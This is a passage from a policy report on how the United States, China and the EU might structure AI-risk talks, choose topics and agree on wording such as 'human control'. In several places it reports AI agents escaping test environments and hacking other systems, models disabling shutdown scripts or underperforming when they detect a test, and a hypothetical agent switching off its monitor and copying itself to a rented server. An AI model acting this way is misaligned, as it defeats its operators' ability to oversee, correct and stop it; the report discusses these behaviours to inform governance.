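The EU also needs its member states' consent. Before the Paris summit, all of them had to vote on whether the EU could endorse a statement, even though it was not binding. The vote opened on 5 February 2025, was extended twice and closed the next evening with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). That was quick, but the governments already had a text to consider. If an American or Chinese negotiator proposed a new paragraph during talks, the EU's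 representative might have to consult 27 capitals before answering.

The difficulty is greater still on military matters. The Commission could not promise, for example, that the French navy would keep a human in charge of a strike. The summits have avoided this problem by covering only civil uses of AI, according to a note to the Paris statement reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The US–China talks have no such limit. If they turned to military AI, either the EU's representative would have to leave or several national governments would have to join.

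Washington's hostility to European digital rules is another obstacle. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI and complained that EU law burdens American technology companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to those companies. An American delegation might reasonably suspect that the EU wanted a seat to spread its AI Act.

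Relations between Brussels and Beijing are also difficult. China's trade surplus with the EU reached €360.6 billion in 2025, up 15% in a year. Ng reports that in June a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that China could cope with worse economic ties, "even to the point of a freeze". China also objects to a draft EU cybersecurity law and to a plan to strengthen European industry. A Chinese official who came to discuss dangerous models with the Commission would probably have instructions to raise these complaints too.

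Finally, each of the three has reason to fear that the other two will combine against it. According to Ng, Beijing wants to stop Brussels from drifting further into the American camp. The Americans can point to Paris, where China and the EU signed a text that the United States had refused. Some people in China would like more such agreement between the two. According to China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), Wang Hong, who heads a business school with campuses in China and Europe, described them as a potential "balancing force" and said that no "single technological hegemon" should define AI's development. Europeans worry that the United States and China will make a bargain that affects Europe without involving it. After the September summit, García Herrero concluded that the rest of the world, "Europe included, is not part of the conversation".

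### What the EU would bring

The EU's best claim to a seat at the talks is its legal power over companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

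These powers cover both American and Chinese models on the European market. A US official who wants to examine a new model needs the developer's consent, but the Commission can require access. The Commission can therefore gather evidence about both countries' models that the American and Chinese governments could not easily get from each other.

The Commission's authority over AI companies may soon face its first big test. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the sort of incident that talks on loss of control should examine. It is uncertain whether the Commission has authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The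 Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, and the Commission has little power over a company that keeps its best model in the laboratory or out of Europe.

### The case for two, three or many

The argument for limiting the talks to the United States and China is that they have the most capable developers and the most to fear from each other. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official, said in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a UN conference, that these two countries have "the most to gain and the most to lose". He expects their conversations to stay at the front of the global debate for that reason, and because wider bodies move too slowly. A small group is also easier to prepare, since each added delegation brings its own expectations. Even with only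 two delegations, the participants in the 2024 Geneva meeting arrived with different agendas, and Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House China policy official, called the meeting "shambolic".

This design depends entirely on one bad relationship. After Geneva, 28 months passed before American and Chinese officials held another confirmed session on AI, and nobody else could call one. Other governments also have little reason to adopt rules that two rivals wrote for themselves. Chen Xia, a columnist in China's Shandong province quoted by Asia Times, already thinks Washington is using the dialogue to push through global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

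Adding the EU would bring in a government that can turn an agreement into law. If the three agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, the Commission could write that definition into its guidance on incident reporting under the AI Act and apply it to American and Chinese companies in Europe, without a vote in the US Congress. The EU could also help when the other two stop talking, since it has working contacts with both.

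But the same legal powers also make the EU harder to include. An American official might be willing to tell China in confidence how a model got out of its test environment. If the Commission were in the room, that official would be giving evidence to a regulator that can fine the company responsible. Knowing this, the company would tell its own government less. The three could agree that the Commission may not use anything it hears in the talks for enforcement, but its AI Office is both the EU's main source of technical expertise and the body that enforces the rules on these models. Until the EU can convincingly separate these two roles, giving it a full seat would probably make the United States and China less frank.

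The case for a wide forum rests on fairness, since the harms can reach countries that have no frontier developer. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Small states can also give the big powers practical help, such as investigating an attack that passes through their networks, and they are more likely to do so if they had a say in the rules.

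At the Geneva conference, Edelman heard people call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. He sees the appeal but doubts that one agency could do the job. Nuclear weapons belong to states, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Purely intergovernmental bodies generally exclude companies and civil society. He also thinks that if national governments can't keep up with the technology, international organisations may find it even harder.

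A more immediate objection is that Washington won't accept UN rules. A large forum can still spread information and help poorer countries, but it cannot limit frontier models while the country with the strongest ones rejects its authority. It may also stop focusing on catastrophic risk. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of endorsers grew from 29 to 89 and the warning about catastrophic harm disappeared.

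Two proposals try to keep the benefits of broad participation without losing focus. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) recommends two tracks of participation, a lasting secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that growing public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI. The summits have hosts through 2028 but still rely on an improvised secretariat. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* favours narrower talks on security risks, in which other states help build consensus between the major powers.

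For now, the case for the US–China format is strongest, because it is the only one in which the governments have promised to warn each other of serious incidents. Adding the EU now would put that promise at risk for a benefit the EU cannot yet guarantee. The case would change if the US–China dialogue lapsed again, or if the two countries agreed on testing methods and wanted a third party to apply them.

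### Including the EU without a full seat

The least demanding option is to brief the EU before and after each session. The EU could then raise its concerns in advance and learn the results without sitting in on confidential discussions. It should ask both governments for briefings, because their accounts can differ, as they did over military AI in November. But whoever gives the briefings decides what to leave out, and can stop giving them after a quarrel. The arrangement has failed if European officials start to learn about sessions from the newspapers.

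Observer status would give the EU more. An observer hears the discussion and may be allowed to speak, but has no veto. The EU is already an observer at the UN General Assembly, where its member states vote. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, the delegate of Cyprus spoke for the EU. The United States and China would both have to agree to an observer, and the problem of a regulator hearing company secrets would remain.

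The EU could also join as a guest for a single subject. France did something similar at Évian, where it invited countries such as India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea to preliminary discussions, according to the Policy Center for the New South. If American and Chinese experts spent a day on how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, European testers could attend only that day.

Countries can share technical work without being invited to the dialogue. EU member states and China already help to draft AI standards at ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies to which the United States also belongs. Jens Eskelund, who leads the EU's chamber of commerce in China, points to this work in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) but warns that "activity is not the same as alignment". Engineers can agree on how to describe a test without revealing any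 results, so the work can continue when relations are poor. It is slow, however, and participants from industry may care more about trade than about catastrophic risk.

The EU could reasonably ask for briefings now and contribute experts to the technical work. If their tests proved useful to both the United States and China, that would be a better argument for inviting the EU to the talks as a guest than its size or its wish to be consulted.

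### What unofficial meetings can do

Unofficial meetings are most useful on new problems, where governments may not have a position yet. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 series on AI and national security for seven years, including the whole period between the official sessions of 2024 and 2026. In *From Geneva*, Edelman, a participant, explains that governments have "total deniability" about what the meetings produce.

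A retired American official in such a meeting might suggest that each country warn the other within 24 hours if a model escapes. If the Chinese experts dislike the idea, the White House has lost nothing, because it didn't make the proposal. If they like it, both sides can tell serving officials that a formal offer might succeed.

Outsiders also have more time. Edelman says officials cannot spend 100 hours on one dialogue or write 50-page studies of every detail, and they rely on experts to do it. Company staff can also take part, whereas purely intergovernmental meetings usually exclude them. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from the Tsinghua research centre CISS, includes an Alibaba researcher among its guests and covers shared terminology and what industry can contribute from first-hand experience. Shared terminology matters because officials who define "frontier model"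 differently could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

The podcast also discusses the common complaint that Track 2 is "merely talking". The complaint is partly right, because an idea has no effect unless a government adopts it. According to Hass, some meetings in the Brookings–Tsinghua series seemed to make no progress, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the participants are describing their own work and any government that used one of their ideas would have little reason to say so.

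Track 1.5 meetings reach governments more directly. One such series began in 2023, and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, took part in its third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, less than four weeks before the official session in New York. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks attended, and the agenda covered AI, political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises an announcement by China's state broadcaster. The series is close enough to government to be a good place to find out whether an official proposal would be welcome, but its broad agenda leaves less time for technical questions than a series devoted to AI would have.

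Europeans have unofficial channels to the United States and to China, but not yet one that includes both. In September 2026, advisory bodies from the EU and China, which represent groups such as employers and workers, discussed AI in Hangzhou. Luka Bogdan, a European member, warned that the consequences of AI getting out of control would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), published on a Chinese state news site. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels run the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which brings outside experts together with senior officials from seven governments, including the EU and the United States but not China. It had reached its 29th dialogue by March 2026.

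Brookings is a partner in both this forum and the series with Tsinghua, so it already knows many of the people a three-way meeting would need. It could invite a few experts from each to compare how their countries would classify the same imagined incident. Washington, Brussels and Beijing could read the results without first deciding whether the EU should join the talks.

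## Choosing which risks to discuss

The September 2026 agreement set no agenda for the US–China dialogue beyond the "risks and benefits" of AI, so the two governments still have to choose its topics. Because each session has only a few hours, a poor choice could waste the first year.

### Three tests for a topic

A risk is suitable for the talks if it threatens every party, if the parties can discuss it without revealing much of military or commercial value, and if each party has officials who can act on what they learn.

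Governments have a reason to be honest about risks that threaten all of them. A terrorist group that used an AI model to make a more contagious virus would endanger Shanghai as much as Chicago. But an AI system that finds submarines helps one navy at the other's expense, and neither government would describe its own system honestly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks to concrete problems "that both sides recognize". Each country would then explain how it handles them, without asking for anything in return.

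The risk of giving away secrets depends on how much detail a useful discussion needs. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive weapons information. Some AI topics can also be discussed without giving away secrets. For example, an official can explain how a laboratory decides that a model needs a biology test without revealing any of the test questions.

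The talks need officials who can act on what they learn. Suppose a Chinese delegate learns that a common way of isolating models during tests doesn't work. The warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can make Chinese laboratories change their practice. An American delegate who received the same warning would have to persuade the companies, because most testing in the United States is voluntary.

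### What official documents count as gravest

Domestic rules are a good place to look for shared concerns, because governments write them mainly for their own companies and regulators. California, the European Union and China have each published a list of serious AI risks.

California enacted its law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

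- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This threshold is far below mass death. A hack of a port by a model acting alone that caused $1.2 billion in damage would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California does not represent the US government, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state.

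The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code lists four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report uses the word "systemic" differently.

China's list of AI risks is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks. The committee was concerned that extremists could use AI to learn about weapons, and it proposed "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn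 it into technical standards faster than the United States does with similar guidance.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), six days before the dialogue's first session in New York. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version focuses more on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks" from AI.

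| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in version 2.0, along with missiles |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, in versions 2.0 and 3.0 |
| Cyberattacks | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes, in version 3.0, whether a person or the model starts the attack |
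| Manipulation of people | No | Yes | Partly, through concerns about online content and emotional dependence |
| How it measures severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large effects on health, safety, security, rights or society; no casualty figure | Grades based on how capable the system is, what it is for and how widely people use it |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Not binding |

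All three documents cover weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but they differ on which cyberattacks they include. If a criminal directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital, the European and Chinese lists would cover the attack, but the cyber part of California's definition would not.

The Chinese list also includes items that Washington would not want to discuss. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists other countries' export controls among the risks to the supply chain. Sheehan and Singer point out that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. An American delegation that agreed to discuss "AI safety" in general could end up discussing chips and censorship, so it would do better to name each risk on the agenda.

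### What two studies found

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared American and Chinese views on a larger scale. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in their original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled any differences by discussion.

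They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable systems, and users' lack of information about the systems they deal with. There was moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, which include help with weapons, hacking and self-replication. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

Within that group, the two countries came closest on weapons, but they tested for different things. American documents focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, listed hazardous chemicals among more than 20 kinds of unacceptable content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model might pass a content test by refusing to answer, but an American tester would still want to know what it could do if someone removed its refusals.

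Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies such as ISO, even though the countries agree on it most. That is sensible, because cabinet ministers may not need to spend time on a subject everyone already agrees on. The researchers caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

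Some of their evidence is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. Chinese concerns have also changed. In 2024 the researchers found only some evidence that China worried about models evading human control. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. A repeat of the study would probably find more agreement on loss of control.

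Bucknall and colleagues identified four ways joint research on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They considered how far each danger applied to four areas of research. They reasoned from technical features and ran no experiment, and they did not weigh the benefits of each area.

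They judged shared protocols and verification methods to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used need not improve any model, although an inspector might learn about a data centre's security.

Shared infrastructure is a harder topic because the same computers can run a safety experiment or train a harmful model. Evaluations are also difficult because a country that shared its best testing techniques could help its rival build better models. Testers use these techniques to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

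This is a problem for Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, and for MacCarthy and Schonander, who see such a comparison as a key part of the talks. The two governments could still discuss who tests a model, at what stage, and what result would delay its release, without sharing their test questions and techniques.

### Four candidates

In May, Bessent chose misuse by non-state actors as the topic. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that his choice moves the talks away from military rivalry and towards a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat". Officials can compare how companies screen their customers or protect a model's parameters from theft without mentioning any pathogens. Regulators and police in both countries could use the results.

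The agenda should define "non-state actors" as terrorists and criminals, because the term could otherwise include private companies. The White House has accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training new models on their answers. If the Americans raised that complaint under this heading, a discussion about terrorists would become a commercial dispute.

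Loss of control over AI would also harm every party to the talks. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese Communist Party fears AI that escapes human control partly because it would escape the Party's control too. American and Chinese scientists have already agreed on how to describe the risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, that risks "from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly" as AI approaches human intelligence.

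A full account of a model's escape might reveal a laboratory's security weaknesses, but the two sides could start with behaviour that is already public. They could compare lists of warning signs that should stop a test, such as a model tampering with its own shutdown script. The main difficulty is that the American government could not promise that a company would stop a test.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure only partly pass the tests. Both countries would suffer if criminals shut down a payment system, and the topic is on the short lists of both MacCarthy and Schonander and the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong. But each government suspects the other of preparing such attacks, and neither will discuss its own operations. Even discussing defence can reveal too much. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the danger to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks.

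The consultant Paul Triolo wants the dialogue to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, among other subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now, and they are probably right. The dialogue could take up a narrower topic, attacks by criminals and by AI agents acting on their own, which TC260 thinks could cause widespread disruption without warning. Bessent's department, the US Treasury, already works with banks on such threats, so it could act on what it learned.

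Military AI could cause the greatest shared harm, because an accidental war between the United States and China could kill millions, but it is a poor fit for this dialogue. A useful discussion of how a targeting system fails would reveal how it works, and neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands any forces. The domestic lists also offer little guidance on military AI, because California's definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

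The two militaries should discuss the subject, and they have already agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. But one part of the subject belongs in the AI dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Civilian systems can malfunction too, so the officials who design the incident channel should plan for such a mistake.

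The dialogue should therefore begin with criminal and terrorist misuse and with loss of control, then turn to cyberattacks in the narrower form. If a session on any of these produces only general statements about responsible AI, the topic is too broad or the wrong officials are attending.

### The hard case: open-weight models

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It loses these powers once it publishes the model's parameters. A terrorist group could download them, train the model further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests, and run that version for years.

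Chinese officials know that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no update can repair every copy. TC260 notes both problems in version 3.0 of the framework, and had already acknowledged in version 2.0 that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

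The case for discussing open-weight models is that a plan to keep powerful AI from terrorists would be seriously incomplete if it didn't cover them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that China's leading models were "only a matter of months behind" the best Western ones, so one of them may soon hack as well as Claude Mythos. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the American and Chinese governments would have to talk before it happened.

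The first argument against asking China to restrict open models is its commercial strategy. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open because China wants them embedded in technology at home and abroad. The Fudan researchers add that supporting tools and cloud services may spread with the models. Beijing would probably see a request for restrictions as an attempt to hold its industry back. Cai warns against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security threat.

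The United States is also in a weak position to ask China to restrict the release of open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says open models have "geostrategic value" and encourages American companies to make them. The Fudan researchers write that developers worldwide increasingly favour Chinese open models because they perform well at little or no cost. American companies use these models, so restricting their release would hurt some American businesses too.

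Open models have safety benefits too. Outsiders can examine them, while the safety rules of closed models are, according to TC260, opaque and hard to audit. Open models also help defenders. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic included no Chinese institutions when it shared Mythos for defensive work, so a strong open model may be the best defence available to a bank in Shanghai.

These arguments are strong against a general ban but weaker against a check on the few most dangerous models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of release in which developers would release a model openly only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A laboratory could still publish most of its models but give the riskiest one only to approved users. China would keep nearly all of its strategy, and American companies could keep the models they already use.

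The evidence would be hard to produce, because a safeguard that works in the laboratory may not survive after release. Version 2.0 of China's framework recommends a partial solution, which is to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. A user can't unlock knowledge that a model never had, though a skilled group might add it later. The method is much less useful against hacking, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to break software.

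The dialogue could therefore take up the limited question of what a developer should check before publishing a model it cannot recall. Each side could explain, for example, whether its testers remove a model's safeguards before they measure what it can do. This would reveal little and commit neither country to a ban. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose pressing China to restrict open models but support technical exchanges on making them more secure.

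China might still refuse. If it did, the talks on non-state actors could continue, but they would cover only closed models, so Bessent could not fairly claim that they were keeping powerful AI out of terrorists' hands.

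## Agreeing on wording across three political and legal systems

Once governments have chosen a risk to discuss, they need a text that each can defend at home. The United States, the European Union and China justify their AI rules differently, but they can still accept the same rule for different reasons. It is more dangerous if they sign the same words but mean different things, because they may not notice the disagreement until there is an incident.

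### How each government justifies its rules

A government's normative system is the set of values, legal principles and political aims by which it justifies its rules.

The European Union regulates AI both as a product and as a possible threat to people's rights. Article 1 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists the law's aims as a working single market, the spread of trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's method comes from EU law on goods such as toys and lifts. The maker of a high-risk system must check it against set requirements and put a CE mark on it before selling it. The rules that go beyond product safety are there to protect fundamental rights. For instance, the Act bans some kinds of social scoring even if the software works as its maker intended.

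Europeans disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. In September 2025, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk uses, and the EU has since delayed them. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has endorsed a slower pace for frontier development, so a Commission negotiator would have to defend both lighter rules for ordinary AI and more caution about the strongest models.

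Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity and national security. Rules on AI therefore need a special justification, and the one the administration accepts most readily is a threat to national security. This helps explain why it rejects regulation in general but still asks developers for early access to their most advanced models.

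American officials describe the danger in different ways. In September Trump called fears about AI a hoax, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to exchange practices with China for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", ChinaTechNews reported. The White House wants fewer rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California passed SB 53 two months later.

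China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Chinese officials speak more about development when they address foreign audiences. When the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the dialogue with Washington in May, he said it should help AI contribute to civilisation and the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

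Views differ within China too. The standards committee TC260 warns of models that disable their own shutdown scripts, while the Foreign Ministry dismissed a similar warning from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law in 2023 that would require permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. Two years later the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets for AI agents and smart devices to spread through almost the whole economy by 2030.

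### What each would refuse to sign

| | Has refused | Would find hard to sign | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Paris summit statement of 2025; any global mechanism to control AI | A binding limit on what companies may train or release; a text that puts the UN in charge | Regulation would hold back the industry, and talks must not turn into global governance |
| European Union | None of the four summit texts | A text that weakens the protections in the AI Act, or one that limits military AI | EU law guarantees the rights behind the Act; defence belongs mainly to the member states |
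| China | The three Seoul summit texts of 2024 | A text justified by democracy or individual rights; one that accepts export controls | Its reasons over Seoul are unclear; it insists on respect for its social system and its right to develop |

The entries on what each party would find hard to sign are predictions, but officials have given strong hints. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In May, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called it a "bottom line" that China and the United States respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common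 Understandings*, 2026).

The reasons a treaty gives for its rules can prevent a government from signing it, even if the government accepts the rules themselves. In 2024 the EU and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Chinese officials might accept some of its duties, such as assessing the risks of an AI system, but they could hardly sign a treaty with that title.

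### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a way around such disputes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on a particular outcome while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One person may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because they might yield medicines. All three can support the same law as long as nobody insists that it give a single reason.

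A rule that developers must guard the parameters of their most dangerous models against theft could work the same way. The EU could accept it to protect people's lives, the United States to keep American technology from terrorists and rivals, and China to protect state security. An explanatory preamble would restart the argument over reasons, so the drafters should leave it out or keep it very short, and let each government give its own reasons in its readout.

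Sunstein also pointed out that people can agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, and disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Diplomats often settle for this kind of agreement because it is easier to reach, but it is less valuable because each government can carry on as before.

How long an agreement lasts depends partly on why the parties accepted it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while that serves its interests. His example of such a truce was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other but either would have suppressed the other if it had become strong enough.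 An overlapping consensus can survive a shift in power that might end a truce.

The understandings between the United States and China are much closer to a truce than to what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports an agreement for its own moral reasons. Both governments fear that terrorists will use powerful AI models, but neither has accepted a principle that would restrain it if it gained a decisive lead in AI. This isn't a reason to reject the agreements, because Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, and rival states rarely meet his standard. He also thought that a truce could grow into a consensus over time, as people came to value the arrangement for its own sake.

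Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers who concentrate on present harms, such as biased software, and those who worry about far more advanced systems could support the same policies without settling which problem matters more. Agreement is harder for governments because they have to worry, as researchers usually don't, that the other side will secretly break the agreement and gain a military advantage.

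In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, do more to undermine trust between East Asia and the West than people suppose, and that parties could sometimes agree on practical matters while differing on values. Their optimism is reasonable where the problem is a badly translated word, but it doesn't help much with Kratsios, who understands what global governance would mean and doesn't want it.

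### What "human control" could mean

The most successful phrase in the talks so far is that AI must remain under human control. Almost nobody objects to the idea, partly because it has at least three meanings. Xi Jinping used the phrase at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent speaks of "human judgment", and European law has rules on "human oversight".

| Reading | What a laboratory would have to do | What the reading leaves out |
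|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear strikes or major military operations | Nothing, unless it supplies the military; a supplier would have to build in a point at which an officer can refuse | Civilian accidents and criminal misuse |
| Operators can stop a model | Keep controls that the model cannot change, practise using them and test whether the model resists | Copies that other people have downloaded; harm that a model does on its operator's orders |
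| The state directs companies and what their models produce | Register its services, filter their answers and obey official orders | A model that escapes from an obedient company |

Washington and Beijing endorsed a narrow military version in their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard recalled in May. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting goes further. He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out in its headline that neither side has explained how this would work. "Major" is undefined, and an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds could technically meet a requirement for human involvement.

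The ability to stop a model matters most for loss of control. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. But the article covers particular uses, such as hiring, not frontier models in general. The EU has also delayed it, so it will not apply to most of those uses until December 2027.

If governments took this reading literally, Xi's own phrase would create a serious problem for China, because most Chinese developers release open-weight models and nobody can stop every copy of one. Beijing would probably accept a duty to stop the copies a company runs itself but reject a duty to stop every copy in the world.

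China already applies much of the third reading at home. A company that offers a chatbot able to influence public opinion must file details of its algorithm with the authorities and pass a security assessment. American officials would refuse any text that appeared to endorse political censorship, but they accept some state direction of AI companies. This year the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models.

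Suppose an AI agent at a laboratory switches off the program that monitors it and copies itself to a rented server. Under the military reading, nothing has gone wrong because no weapon is involved, but the operators have plainly lost control of the agent. An official who thinks mainly of state direction might be satisfied if the company reported the escape and obeyed an order to shut the server down. Three delegates could therefore read the same sentence and disagree about whether anyone had violated it.

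Xi called for AI to stay under the control of 人类 (humankind), according to the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). That word could refer to a president, a company engineer or a Party official. A delegation that receives this phrase in a draft should ask which people, systems and decisions it covers.

### Three translation problems

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of 人工智能安全风险. Xinhua translated this as "safety risks" of AI, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "security risks", and both translations are correct.

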